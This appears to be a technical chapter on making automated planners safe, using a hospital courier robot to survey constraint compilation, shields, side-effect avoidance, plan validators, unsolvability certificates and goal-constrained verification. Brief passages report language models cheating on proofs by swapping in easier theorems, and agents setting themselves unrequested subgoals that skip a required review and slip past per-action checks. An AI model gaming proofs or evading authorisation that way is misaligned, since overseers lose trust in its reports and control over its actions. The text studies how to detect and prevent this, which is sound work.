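| Automaton's current state | After a state that obeys the rule | After a state that breaks it |
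|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | broken |
| broken | broken | broken |

The automaton starts as "intact" and accepts a plan if it is still "intact" at the end. On the five-action plan, it changes to "broken" when the robot enters the pharmacy with the sample, and no later action changes it back.

The program can store the automaton's state in the planning task as a new atom, `(rule-broken)`. Any action that leads to a forbidden state adds this atom, and no action deletes it. The goal becomes `(and (at sample lab) (not (rule-broken)))`, which an ordinary planner can handle. The planner may still waste time extending plans that have already broken the rule.

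Blocking the harmful actions themselves is more efficient. The program uses regression, which replaces each atom in the rule with whatever must be true before an action for that atom to be true after it.

For the move from the ward to the pharmacy, `(robot-at pharmacy)` becomes simply "true", because the move adds it, and `(holding sample)` stays as it is, because the move doesn't affect it. The rule then reduces to "the robot isn't holding the sample", which becomes a new precondition. The move from the lab to the pharmacy gets the same precondition. Picking up the sample in the pharmacy would always break the rule, so the program removes that action. The other 15 of the 18 actions don't change. In PDDL, the new version of `move` is:

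```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?from)
                     (not (= ?from ?to))
                     (or (not (= ?to pharmacy))
                         (not (holding sample))))
  :effect (and (robot-at ?to)
               (not (robot-at ?from))))
```

A separate test has to confirm that the initial state obeys the rule, because preconditions control only what happens after it.

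Some rules depend on what happened earlier in the plan. Suppose the robot has to visit the ward before it first enters the lab, which PDDL3 expresses as `(sometime-before (robot-at lab) (robot-at ward))`. The current state doesn't show where the robot has been, so the automaton needs three states: "not yet visited", "visited" and "broken". The program adds an atom `(visited-ward)` and makes it an effect of every move to the ward and a precondition of every move to the lab. For complicated LTLf formulas, the automaton can become too large to build.

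A planner can enforce a rule that some condition must never become true without the rule being compiled. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) presents techniques for doing this. As the planner searches, it learns which states lead inevitably to a violation and can abandon them early. In a large experiment, these techniques often did better than compiling the rule or just discarding the states that break it.

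### When actions have uncertain outcomes

So far, every action has had one predictable outcome. Suppose instead that the robot takes a lift from the ward to the lab, and the lift sometimes stops at the pharmacy. The direct route can then break the rule by chance. Fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning covers such cases, where an action can have several outcomes and the system observes which one occurred. The solution is a strategy that specifies each action based on what has happened so far.

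A strong solution always reaches the goal in a finite number of steps. A strong-cyclic solution may have to retry, but it reaches the goal with probability 1 if every outcome has a nonzero probability. If the robot's gripper sometimes fails to release the sample, the robot can keep trying. It can't rely on retries with the unreliable lift, because a single wrong stop breaks the rule.

*Shielded FOND*, by Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, combines this kind of planning with safety rules called shields. A strategy has to reach the goal and satisfy the shield at every step of every possible run. With the unreliable lift, no strategy can safely deliver the sample, so the system again has to refuse.

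They write shields in a temporal logic that looks only at the past. Its basic operators are "yesterday", for what was true in the previous state, and "since", for what has stayed true since some event. From these they derive others, such as "once", for what was true now or at some earlier time. A program can evaluate such formulas step by step, because

once *p* = *p* or yesterday(once *p*)

To track whether the robot has been to the ward, the program needs one extra atom that records whether "once in the ward" was true in the previous state. Past-only logic can express the same properties as LTLf, but planning with it takes less time in the worst case. The time needed to solve a FOND problem can grow exponentially with the size of a past-only goal, and doubly exponentially with the size of an LTLf goal.

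Bonassi and colleagues tested three ways of encoding a shield in an ordinary FOND problem. TEG (temporally extended goal) leaves the actions unchanged and requires at the end that the shield was never broken. VDT (violation-detection technique) makes the shield a precondition of every action and part of the goal, so a run can't continue after a violation. RE uses regression to block an action if any of its possible outcomes would break the shield.

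In the courier's original domain, TEG produces 78 reachable states. In 33 of them no earlier state broke the rule, and in the other 45 one did. VDT leaves only the 33, which are the 30 safe states and the 3 forbidden ones where a run has to stop. RE leaves only the 30 safe states.

The benchmarks contained 56 problems in three domains: a cleaning robot with a battery, an arm that can lift one or two blocks, and a robot that delivers coffee and may spill it. The shields included requirements to keep some charge in the battery, finish subgoals in a fixed order, clean each room before leaving it, and recharge fully at least once every four states. Each problem had a 15-minute time limit.

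| Domain and type of shield | Problems | Solved with TEG | Solved with VDT | Solved with RE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, simple condition | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Cleaning, order of subgoals | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Cleaning, required condition | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Cleaning, regular interval | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Blocks, simple condition | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Blocks, order of subgoals | 8 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Coffee, required condition | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
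| Coffee, regular interval | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 56 | 31 | 52 | 47 |

VDT solved the most problems even though RE has fewer reachable states. RE added as many as 17,332 auxiliary rules to predict the effects of actions, while VDT added an average of 41, and the planner spent much of its time evaluating RE's rules. All the tests used one planner, myND, so the ranking of VDT and RE could change with a planner that handles such rules faster. TEG's poor results are more likely to hold for other planners, because TEG forces any planner to deal with runs that have already failed.

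VDT is a good choice if the planner finishes its strategy before the robot moves. If the system plans while the robot is moving, VDT may detect the violation only when the robot is already in the pharmacy. Bonassi and colleagues therefore consider regression necessary when a system can't correct a violation afterwards. Regression would add little overhead for the courier, since the rule affects only three actions.

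### Side effects that nobody thought to forbid

Shields and constraints prevent only the harms that someone has specified. Klassen and McIlraith's *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* looks for ways to limit the others. It defines a side effect as any change to the state that a plan causes but the goal doesn't explicitly specify. For a classical planner, this means every atom whose truth value differs between the start and end of the plan, unless the goal required the change. The simplest policy is to choose the plan with the fewest side effects.

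This policy gives strange results for the courier:

| Plan for `(at sample lab)` | Side effects at the end | Obeys the pharmacy rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Four actions, direct | 3 | yes |
| The same, then back to the pharmacy | 1 | yes |
| Five actions, through the pharmacy with the sample | 3 | no |
| Six actions, leaving the medicine in the ward | 5 | yes |
| Ten actions, taking the medicine out and back | 1 | yes |

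Counting side effects correctly ranks the six-action plan worst for unrequested changes. But it gives the direct plan and the one through the pharmacy the same score, because they end in the same state. It also ranks the ten-action detour among the best plans, because the medicine is back in its place by the end. No plan can score zero, because the sample has to leave the ward. Klassen and McIlraith call such changes necessary side effects.

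They also suggest adding up the changes in every state along the way. Their example is someone who leaves the house door open while out buying groceries and locks it only on returning. For the courier robot, counting the atoms that differ from the initial state after each action gives the direct plan a score of 16 and the five-action plan a score of 19. The direct plan is preferred only because it is shorter. Holding the sample in the pharmacy, which is forbidden, counts as 3 changes, while holding it in the ward counts as 5, because the robot started in the pharmacy.

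Many changes matter only because they hinder someone. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, defines a goal side effect as making a goal unreachable for another agent that could have reached it before. A plan has a policy side effect if the agent's usual way of reaching the goal no longer works, even if another way does. Suppose the robot leaves the medicine in the ward. If the pharmacist can't leave the pharmacy, the robot has prevented the pharmacist from dispensing it, which is a goal side effect. If the pharmacist can fetch it, the robot has only disrupted the usual routine, which is a policy side effect.

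To find plans with few goal side effects, the planner needs a list of goals that other agents might have, each weighted by its importance or probability. Once the robot achieves its own goal, the compiled task saves a copy of the state. The planner then tries to achieve each listed goal from that copy, resetting the state after each one. Every goal it can't achieve adds its weight to the plan's penalty, so the plan with the lowest penalty does the least damage to what other agents can still do.

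Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory, blocking a beaver and a raccoon. The truck can clean at most three patches of oil. Ordinary planning caused 17 changes and blocked all three of the animals' possible goals. Minimising changes reduced them to 13 but still blocked all three goals. When the planner took the animals' goals into account, it blocked only one. This is good evidence against using the number of changes as a measure of harm, although the researchers designed the example to show the problem.

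Limiting side effects also makes planning slower. In 12 test problems, ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, while the methods that limited side effects took at least ten times as long. In one storage problem, tripling the number of objects raised the time to prepare the task from about 1 second to about 50, although none of the extra objects were relevant.

The hospital could start with its four permitted goals as the goals to protect. But if the courier acts next, no plan for the sample can have a goal side effect, because in this small world the courier can undo everything it does. The method also covers only what happens after the plan ends, so it doesn't protect a nurse who needs the medicine while the courier is carrying it around.

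These methods also miss any change that the domain model has no atom for, such as contamination of the pharmacy. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect models learned from data to help in one way, because they may contain atoms for side effects that no user thought of. But they also expect users who didn't build the model to be less likely to know what to mention in a goal.

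### Judging the means together with the end

Some harms are acceptable as a side effect of pursuing a good goal but not as a means of achieving it. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) turns several ethical principles into tests for whole plans. The modeller gives each action and fact a numerical value, which is negative for those that are morally bad, and the value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts.

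Their examples include two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. The table shows the results of their six tests for both cases and for the courier's six-action plan, assuming the sample in the lab is worth 2, the medicine in the ward is worth −1, and everything else is worth 0.

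| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull lever | Push man | Six-action plan | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | no action is bad in itself | yes | no | yes | polynomial time |
| Utilitarian | no reachable state has a higher value than its final state | yes | yes | no | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | skipping some of its actions would not avoid any harm in its final state | no | no | no | coNP-complete |
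| Asimovian | no other plan would avoid any harm in its final state | no | no | no | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm in its final state is a means to the goal | yes | no | yes | coNP-complete |
| Double effect | it passes the deontological and instrumental-harm tests, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the final state has positive value | yes | no | yes | coNP-complete |

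Lindner and colleagues test whether a harm is a means to the goal by removing the harmful effect from one or more actions and running the plan again. If the goal then fails, the harm was a means. In the bridge case, the five people die if the man doesn't land on the track. In the courier case, the sample still reaches the lab if the medicine never arrives in the ward, so misplacing the medicine is only a by-product.

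The double-effect test therefore permits the six-action plan, which has a total value of 1, even though the direct plan delivers the sample without misplacing the medicine. The test does not check whether a less harmful plan is available, so a hospital that relied on it would accept a harm it could easily have avoided.

The do-no-harm test is difficult because a harm may depend on a combination of actions. A six-action plan has 64 subsets of actions that could be skipped, and each extra action doubles that number. Utilitarian and Asimovian checks can be harder still, because they require comparing the plan with everything else the robot could have done. The deontological check requires examining each action only once.

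With the same values, the five-action plan through the pharmacy passes all six tests. None of its actions is bad in itself, and no other final state is better. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their do-no-harm test allows temporary harm, which `dont-disturb` forbids. They suggest adding a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true, as `(rule-broken)` does.

If the hospital gives `(rule-broken)` a value of −1, the do-no-harm and Asimovian tests reject the five-action plan. The double-effect test still permits it, because in the model breaking the rule isn't what gets the sample to the lab, and the total value is 1. That test would reject the plan if the value were −3, so the outcome depends on a number that the hospital had to make up.

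### Hard rules and penalties

Penalties have the same weakness. Suppose most of the robot's actions cost 1, but the direct trip from the ward to the lab costs 4 because of a slow lift. The direct plan costs 7, while the plan through the pharmacy costs 5 plus the penalty for breaking the rule. If the penalty is below 2, the planner sends the sample through the pharmacy. A change to the lift's timetable could therefore change the robot's behaviour even if the rule stays the same.

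A penalty can also fail to prevent a violation, no matter how large it is. Klassen and McIlraith's methods make the original goal compulsory and treat avoiding side effects as only a preference. If the pharmacy rule were such a preference and the door between the ward and the lab were shut, the planner would break the rule, because every plan that reaches the goal breaks it. To prevent this, the owners would have to make the rule compulsory or let the planner abandon the goal when the penalty exceeds the goal's value.

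Weld and Etzioni preferred constraints to penalties partly because constraints take less computation. With penalties, the planner has to find the best plan and may have to examine every plan to do so, whereas with constraints it can stop at the first acceptable one. They accepted that constraints can express less than a numerical scale of good and bad outcomes.

Penalties are better suited to side effects that are undesirable but sometimes unavoidable. A hard rule against all unrequested changes would stop every delivery, because the sample has to leave the ward. For the courier, the pharmacy rule should be a hard constraint, and the requested goal should come next. Penalties should affect only the choice among safe plans that achieve the goal, for example by favouring those that leave the medicine where it was.

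A hard rule has only the exceptions that the owners write into it. If the hospital accepts sealed samples in the pharmacy, it can change the rule to forbid only unsealed ones and give the robot an action for sealing samples. With the ward door shut, the robot could then pick up the sample, seal it and deliver it through the pharmacy in six actions.

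## Proving that every plan for a permitted goal is safe

A planner may return any plan that solves its task, so watching it produce a few safe plans doesn't show that the next one will keep the sample out of the pharmacy. The hospital could try to prove three different claims about the courier, each with its own tool:

| Claim | Example | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| This plan is valid | The four-action plan delivers the sample | plan validator |
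| No plan reaches a forbidden state | The robot can never be in the pharmacy with the sample | unsolvability certificate |
| Every plan for this goal is safe | However the robot delivers the sample to the lab, it avoids the pharmacy on the way | goal-constrained verification |

A valid plan can be unsafe, like the five-action plan through the pharmacy. If no plan can reach a forbidden state, every plan for every goal is safe. Even in a domain where forbidden states are reachable, all plans for a particular goal are safe if none of them passes through a forbidden state.

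### Checking a single plan

Even a program that simply checks a plan action by action can have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found bugs in both of the validators they examined. VAL, the best-known one, confuses certain atoms. If a state contains `(P O AOB)`, VAL accepts an action that requires `(P OA OB)`, probably because the names form the same string when joined. They used this bug to construct incorrect plans that VAL accepts. VAL also crashed on 111 instances from planning competitions. INVAL, which is slower but follows the definition of PDDL more closely, can run forever on a domain with circular types.

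Abdulaziz and Lammich then wrote their own validator in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They first defined what a valid plan is, which took about 50 lines, compared with 224 lines for the same part of VAL. People can read a definition of that length and judge whether it is right. They then wrote a faster program for doing the check and proved that, for any problem *P* and plan π,

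check(*P*, π) succeeds ⟺ *P* is well-formed and π is a valid plan for *P*

The validator therefore never accepts an invalid plan and never rejects a valid one for a well-formed problem. It is also fast. On 70 plans from one domain, its slowest run took about two and a half times as long as VAL's slowest, and INVAL's slowest took 39 times as long as that. The proof doesn't cover the code that displays the result or the parser that reads the PDDL files, so a parser error could still make the validator check the wrong problem.

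This validator doesn't support state-trajectory constraints, so it can't read the pharmacy rule if the hospital writes it with `always`. But it supports "or", "not" and "=" in preconditions, so the hospital can build the rule into `move` instead. The validator would then reject the five-action plan at the third action, when the robot tries to enter the pharmacy with the sample. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) extends the approach to actions that take time.

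The hospital can't validate every plan for `(at sample lab)`, because the robot can drive back and forth any number of times before delivering the sample.

### Proving that a forbidden state is out of reach

To find out whether the robot can ever be in the pharmacy with the sample, the hospital can give a planner that state as its goal:

```
(:goal (and (robot-at pharmacy) (holding sample)))
```

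In the courier's original domain, the planner finds a three-action plan: drive to the ward, pick up the sample, and drive back. If the hospital has built the rule into the actions, the planner reports that the task is unsolvable.

That report is harder to check than a plan. A planner that stops too early because of a bug gives the same answer as one that has searched every possibility. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, mention that the first competition for detecting unsolvable tasks had a rule to disqualify a planner from a domain if it wrongly called a task unsolvable, in order to discourage guessing. They propose that planners also produce a certificate that a separate program can check. The certificate is a set *C* of states with three properties:

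1. The initial state is in *C*.
2. No goal state is in *C*. Here, the goal states are the forbidden ones.
3. Every action that is possible in a state in *C* leads to a state in *C*.

The robot starts in *C* and no action can take it out, so it never reaches a forbidden state. A certificate also exists for every unsolvable task, because the set of all reachable states has these three properties.

*C* can be much larger than the set of reachable states, which often makes it easier to describe. For the courier with the rule built in, a natural first attempt is the set of all states in which "the robot is not in the pharmacy or is not holding the sample". This set has the first two properties but not the third, because it includes nonsensical states in which the robot is in the ward and the pharmacy at once. If the robot picks up the sample in the ward in such a state, it is then also holding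 the sample in the pharmacy, which puts the new state outside the set.

The hospital can fix this by adding, for each pair of places, the condition that the robot is never in both at once. The resulting four conditions describe 1,792 sets of atoms. Most are still nonsensical, but that doesn't matter, because none of the robot's 17 remaining actions leads from one of these sets to a set outside the 1,792. The verifier can check this one action at a time, without searching for plans.

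Eriksson and colleagues prove that a verifier can check certificates quickly, relative to their size, if the planner writes them in a suitable form. Binary decision diagrams are one such form, and lists of conditions with at most two atoms each, like the courier's, are another. The certificates themselves can be very large, however. The researchers tested a prototype on 702 unsolvable tasks with two heuristics, which are methods for estimating how far a state is from the goal and for recognising hopeless states:

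| Heuristic | Tasks found unsolvable without certificates | Certificates produced | Certificates verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| h^max | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

The planner had 30 minutes for each task, and the verifier had four hours. The verifier failed only when it ran out of time or memory, never because it found a false certificate. These results come from a first, unoptimised implementation, so they probably understate what is possible today.

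The verifier can have bugs too. Reservoir, a catalogue of software for the proof assistant Lean, has an entry titled *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning*, which describes a certificate checker that its developer has proved correct. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) addresses the same problem for tasks in which timing matters.

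### Proving that every plan for one goal is safe

Some domains can't have a certificate because their actions can lead to harm. For example, a diver can drown, and a domain model that ruled this out would be wrong. The owners can still ask whether a planner would ever return a plan in which the diver drowns.

In *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties*, Shrinah and Eder point out that earlier verification methods ignored the goal. These methods searched for any sequence of actions that broke a property, including sequences no planner would return. In one case, a planner had to schedule five activities that produced data. The buffer held only four blocks, and the schedule could include only two activities that freed space. A model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviour for violations, found a schedule that used both space-freeing activities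 at the start, when the buffer was empty. The buffer then filled up, and the fifth data-producing activity never took place. The schedule broke the requirement to include five of these activities, but it also failed to achieve the goal, so no correct planner would have returned it.

An engineer who tries to remove a false alarm like this may restrict the domain needlessly or introduce a real error. Shrinah and Eder therefore count a sequence as a valid counterexample only if it achieves the goal, breaks the safety property and is not redundant. A plan is redundant if deleting some of its actions leaves a plan that still achieves the goal.

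Let *g* be the goal and *p* the condition that must hold in every state. Their method has four steps:

1. Check that *g* is achievable. Otherwise there are no plans, and any claim about all of them is trivially true.
2. Translate the domain model and initial state into the model checker's language. Call the result M.
3. Add "*g* is false" as a precondition of every action, so that nothing can happen once the goal is true. Call this version M′.
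4. Ask the model checker whether every run of M′ satisfies

p′ = ¬(F(¬p) ∧ F(g))

This formula is false for a run that both breaks the rule and reaches the goal. If the model checker finds such a run, the violation must have happened no later than the moment the goal became true, because the run stops there. If it finds none, every run that reaches the goal satisfies *p* throughout:

F(g) ⇒ G(p)

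The hospital can also do this by asking a planner that supports state-trajectory constraints for a plan that achieves the goal and breaks the rule. If the planner searches every possibility and finds no such plan, every plan for that goal follows the rule.

Shrinah and Eder demonstrated the method on a simplified planning problem about cave diving. A diver can carry up to four oxygen tanks and uses one for each swim or photograph. The diver can surface only at the entrance. The safety property is that the diver must never be elsewhere underwater without a full tank, either carried or left at that spot. The goal is to photograph a location called L1 and get out of the water. They made four checks, using the model checker Spin and the planner MIPS-XXL:

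| What they checked | Result | Why it isn't a valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| The safety property alone | The diver swims to L1 with one tank and runs out of air | The diver takes no photograph |
| The property and the photograph | The diver swims to L1 with two tanks, takes the photograph and runs out of air | The diver never surfaces |
| The property and the full goal, with actions allowed after the goal (Spin only) | The diver completes the mission with four tanks, dives again and runs out of air | The planner would have stopped after the mission |
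| The full method | No counterexample | – |

The second result is a false alarm only if nobody can give the planner the photograph alone as a goal. Given that goal, the planner could return this plan, and the diver would drown. Shrinah and Eder assume that such a goal is illegal, and a membership test can enforce this. Without that test, a proof about the full goal gives no protection when someone leaves out returning to the surface. A test that accepts weaker versions of a permitted goal would also let the photograph-only goal through.

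### What the extra check costs

Shrinah and Eder measured how many states each tool had to examine in two artificial models, each with just over a million combinations of values. In the first, they kept the goal at a fixed depth and varied the number of steps to an error. If the error came before the goal, their method examined more states than ordinary verification because it had to continue from the error to the goal. If the error came after the goal, ordinary verification reported it, while their method had to search every state it could reach to confirm that the error didn't matter.

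The second model had no error, and they varied the depth of the goal. Spin examined fewer states with their method because it never had to search beyond the goal. MIPS-XXL examined more once the goal was over three steps deep, because the constraint made the model more complicated. The amount of extra computation therefore depends on the tool, and it may be quite different in a realistic domain.

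The result of a check also covers only one goal from one initial state. It is valid only if the translation into the model checker's language is correct, and Shrinah and Eder left showing this for future work. They limit the result to planners that never return redundant plans.

### The pharmacy rule under the same test

For the courier, *p* means that the robot isn't in the pharmacy with the sample. In the original domain, the method gives these results for the four permitted goals:

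| Goal | Shortest unsafe plan that M′ allows | Is it redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| `(at sample lab)` | 5 actions, through the pharmacy | no |
| `(at medicine ward)` | 7 actions, bringing the sample to the pharmacy first | yes |
| `(robot-at pharmacy)` | none, because the goal is already true | – |
| Both deliveries | 7 actions, medicine first, then the sample through the pharmacy | no |

The second row shows a gap in the method. In the seven-action plan, the robot fetches the sample from the ward, puts it down in the pharmacy, and then takes the medicine to the ward. The last three actions would have been enough, so the plan is redundant and isn't a valid counterexample by Shrinah and Eder's definition. M′ blocks only actions after the goal, not detours before it, although their proof concludes that every counterexample from M′ is valid.

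This makes the method stricter than intended, which is the safer kind of error because at worst the hospital gets an unnecessary warning. A clean result also covers more planners than Shrinah and Eder suggest, because it applies to any plan that stops as soon as the goal is true, even a wasteful one. The hospital should probably take the seven-action plan seriously unless its planner always finds the shortest plan.

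Once the hospital builds the pharmacy rule into the actions, the method finds no counterexample for any of the four goals.

### How a closed goal space reduces the work

Each check covers one goal and one initial state, so the number of checks depends on how many goals the system accepts. The courier has 4 permitted goals and 45 reachable states, which makes at most 180 cases. The goal is already true in 42 of these. If the hospital accepted all 124 distinct goals, there would be 5,580 cases. The open goal space that forbids only goals requiring medicine in the lab accepts 100 goals, which makes 4,500 cases.

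The difference grows quickly. With ten items, the courier has 767,637 reachable states and about 18.6 million distinct goals, which makes about 14 trillion cases. A closed list of 100 goals would reduce this to about 77 million cases. Similarly, Shrinah and Eder expect that exhaustive verification could be practical where the set of goals is small.

The hospital can't limit its checks to the original initial state, because every request leaves the robot somewhere new. Suppose a nurse cancels the delivery just after the robot has picked up the sample in the ward, and the next request sends it back to the pharmacy. The shortest plan, a single move, breaks the rule. `(robot-at pharmacy)` passed the check from the original initial state because the robot was already there.

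The same applies to the cave diver example. Shrinah and Eder could dismiss the fatal second dive because the planner stops after the first mission. If someone then asks for another photograph, the diver starts with fewer full tanks, and the first proof doesn't cover the new plan.

When a certificate exists, it can replace many of these checks. The courier's four conditions hold in 42 of the 45 states, all except the three that already break the rule. No sequence of actions from any of those 42 states can break the rule, whatever the goal. But in 12 of the 42, the sample is in the pharmacy, where the robot can no longer pick it up. A person would have to move it before the robot could deliver it to the lab.

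### Repairing a domain that allows a forbidden state

If a planner finds a way to the forbidden state, somebody has to change the domain. Pozanco and colleagues, whose approval workflow could leave an application both approved and escalated, automate this step. Their programs search for the smallest set of changes that makes the forbidden state unreachable. Each change adds a precondition to an action, removes an atom from those the action makes true, or adds an atom to those it makes false.

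They prove that such changes can never create a new plan for any goal. This rules out a risk of repairs made by hand, which may open another route to the forbidden state. But the proof also applies to permitted goals, so a repair cannot add plans for them, and it may remove every plan they have.

Pozanco and colleagues compare three approaches:

- ALLMIN lists every plan that reaches the forbidden state without visiting any state twice. It then solves an optimisation problem to find the fewest changes that block them all.
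- Search methods try changes one at a time. After each change, a planner looks for a remaining plan, and the next change must block that plan. Breadth-first search tries every single change before any pair, so the first repair it finds is the smallest.
- AGA, short for action goal achievers, picks the atom of the forbidden state that the fewest actions can make true, and removes it from those actions' effects.

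They tested these methods on 90 tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each. Fifty tasks came from five standard planning domains, and the other 40 were artificial, with a known number of routes to the forbidden state. AGA repaired all 90. A version of ALLMIN that considered only 100 plans repaired 49, depth-first search repaired 43 and breadth-first search 42. The full version of ALLMIN repaired all 40 artificial tasks but none of the standard ones, which usually have far too many plans to list.

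AGA's speed comes at the price of larger repairs, as the artificial tasks show:

| Routes to the forbidden state | Fewest changes possible | Changes made by AGA | Average time, ALLMIN | Average time, AGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 1.1 s | 0.6 s |
| 16 | 11 | 16 | 5.6 s | 1.1 s |
| 32 | 21 | 32 | 69 s | 2.7 s |
| 64 | 40 | 64 | 1,031 s | 11 s |

A small repair can be a bad one. In the standard domains, one change was often enough because it disabled something every plan needed. Some repairs also made little sense. In a block-stacking domain, one program required a block to be on top of itself before the robot could act. In a satellite domain, another required an instrument to be calibrated before the satellite could calibrate it. Owners can exclude such repairs by restricting which changes the program may make.

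For the courier, the smallest repair makes one change, removing `(holding sample)` from the effects of picking up the sample in the ward. The robot can then never carry the sample into the pharmacy, but it can't deliver it to the lab either, so two of the four permitted goals become impossible. Every other one-change repair has the same result. AGA would make three changes, one for each place where the robot could pick up the sample.

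The hospital can keep all four goals achievable by requiring the robot's hand to be empty when it moves from the ward or the lab to the pharmacy. The robot can then no longer bring medicine back to the pharmacy, but that isn't necessary for any permitted goal. If the sample might start in the pharmacy, the hospital must also stop the robot from picking it up there.

A program that minimises changes will never choose this repair, because it only has to make the forbidden state unreachable. So after any repair, the hospital has to check that each permitted goal still has a plan. This takes four planner runs for the original initial state, and more if the robot can start elsewhere.

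The one-change repair also makes the model describe the robot incorrectly. Editing the PDDL doesn't change how the courier's gripper works, so if the robot carried out the repaired action, it would pick up the sample while the model recorded the sample as being nowhere. An approval workflow can avoid this problem because its actions are software, which a programmer can change to match the repaired model. For a physical robot, the owners should allow only new preconditions, which restrict when the robot acts without changing the description of what its actions do.

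### Proving a program correct for every task

Engineers often rely on tests instead of proofs. Shrinah and Eder mention that Smith and colleagues validated Remote Agent, the software that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, by testing scenarios and examining its model. Scenario tests cover only the situations that somebody thinks to try.

In generalised planning, one program produces the plans for every task in a domain, however many objects the task contains. Language models had already written programs that solved every test task in 14 domains, but researchers had to work out by hand whether the programs would solve all other tasks too. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write both the program and a proof in Lean. The proof must show that for every initial state *s* and goal *g* that meet certain conditions, each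 action in the program's plan is possible and the final state satisfies *g*. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks proofs, then accepts or rejects the proof.

This worked for 12 of 13 domains. For seven, the model produced a complete proof within four attempts. The other six were too complicated to prove in one go, so the model wrote an outline and completed it piece by piece, which succeeded for five. The whole process took 9 to 54 minutes per domain. The one domain left without a proof was a transport domain, but its program may well be correct, since it solved every easy and medium test task.

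Language models sometimes cheat when writing proofs, for example by replacing the theorem with an easier one. Stein and colleagues therefore check that the theorem is exactly the one they asked for and that the proof adds no assumptions. They also reject code that changes how Lean reads later code, and they recheck the finished proof from scratch.

The researchers themselves supplied a correct strategy for each domain and wrote the conditions that define a legitimate task. A proof applies only to tasks that meet those conditions. It also depends on the program that converts PDDL into Lean, whose correctness the researchers argue for on paper.

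These proofs show that the program achieves its goal but not that it does so safely, so the hospital would have to add the pharmacy rule to the theorem. For `(at sample lab)`, the program could be simple: put down the medicine if the robot is holding it, go to the sample, pick it up, drive straight to the lab and put it down. The hospital would also have to exclude tasks in which the sample starts in the pharmacy. Such a proof could cover a hospital with any number of samples, but only the plans that this program produces, so the robot would have to use the program instead of an ordinary planner.

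### When the model is wrong

All of these proofs are about the domain model. Shrinah and Eder warn that a model may be inconsistent, incomplete or inaccurate, and that a planner using such a model may find no plan, or produce one that fails in practice or is dangerous.

Suppose the corridor from the ward to the lab runs past the counter where pharmacists prepare medicines. In the model, the robot is in the ward before the move and in the lab after it, with no location in between. The four-action plan passes the validator, the certificate is correct, and the model checker finds no counterexample. Yet the robot carries blood through the area that the rule was meant to protect on every delivery. The hospital has to add the corridor to the model as a separate location and repeat the proofs to fix this.

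The model also leaves out other people. A pharmacist could find a stray sample and hand it to the robot, which would then be in the pharmacy with the sample without having picked it up. The certificate's third property covers only the actions in the model, so it doesn't rule this out. The hospital could add an action for the pharmacist, but then the forbidden state would be reachable and no certificate would exist.

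Supervised trial runs can reveal errors like these. Someone who follows the robot from the ward to the lab will notice the counter on the first trip. But a pharmacist may hand the robot a sample only once a year, so a week of trials would probably miss that case.

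## Checking goals that the system sets for itself

A membership test at the start of a task covers only the goals that exist then. Suppose the courier's goal, `(at sample lab)`, passed the test, and the courier has picked up the sample in the ward. It then finds the door to the lab locked, and the only other route goes through the pharmacy, which the hospital's rule forbids. A simple robot would stop and report a failure, but a more independent one might give itself a new goal, such as storing the sample somewhere until the door opens. Nobody requested that goal, so a check on requests doesn't cover it.

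Checking each action separately doesn't solve the problem either. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to diagnose a failed software deployment. The agent may select an unreviewed version of the program, record a review, and send users' traffic to the selected version, but traffic must never reach an unreviewed version. If the agent replaces its goal with "the service responds", it can skip the review. It would still send the traffic with the same action as in the safe case, so a check that considers only that action gives the same result in both cases.

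A system that sets its own goals can also submit far more goals to the test than people do. Suppose the test relies on a language model that accepts 1 in 1,000 unauthorised goals. If the system proposes 1,000 unauthorised goals and the model's errors are independent, the chance that the model accepts at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A planner that sets short-term goals several times per second, like the one in *Killzone 2*, could propose that many within minutes.

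### From an unexpected observation to a new goal

Goal reasoning is the branch of planning research concerned with systems that choose and revise their own goals. One common design, goal-driven autonomy, repeats four steps while a plan is running:

1. The system compares what it observes with what the plan predicted. The courier should be in the lab by now, but it is still in the ward.
2. It looks for an explanation, for example that the lab has closed for the day.
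3. It formulates goals that respond to the explanation, such as `(at sample ward)` or `(at sample pharmacy)`.
4. It decides which goals to pursue now, which to postpone and which to drop.

The membership test belongs between the third and fourth steps. The hospital's list contains neither of these new goals, so a closed goal space rejects both, and the robot stays in the ward holding the sample. It is correct to reject storing blood in the pharmacy, but rejecting the goal of putting the sample back is a false rejection, and no nurse has a refused request to complain about. Owners of such a system should therefore add recovery goals to the permitted set in advance, such as returning an item to where the robot picked it up.

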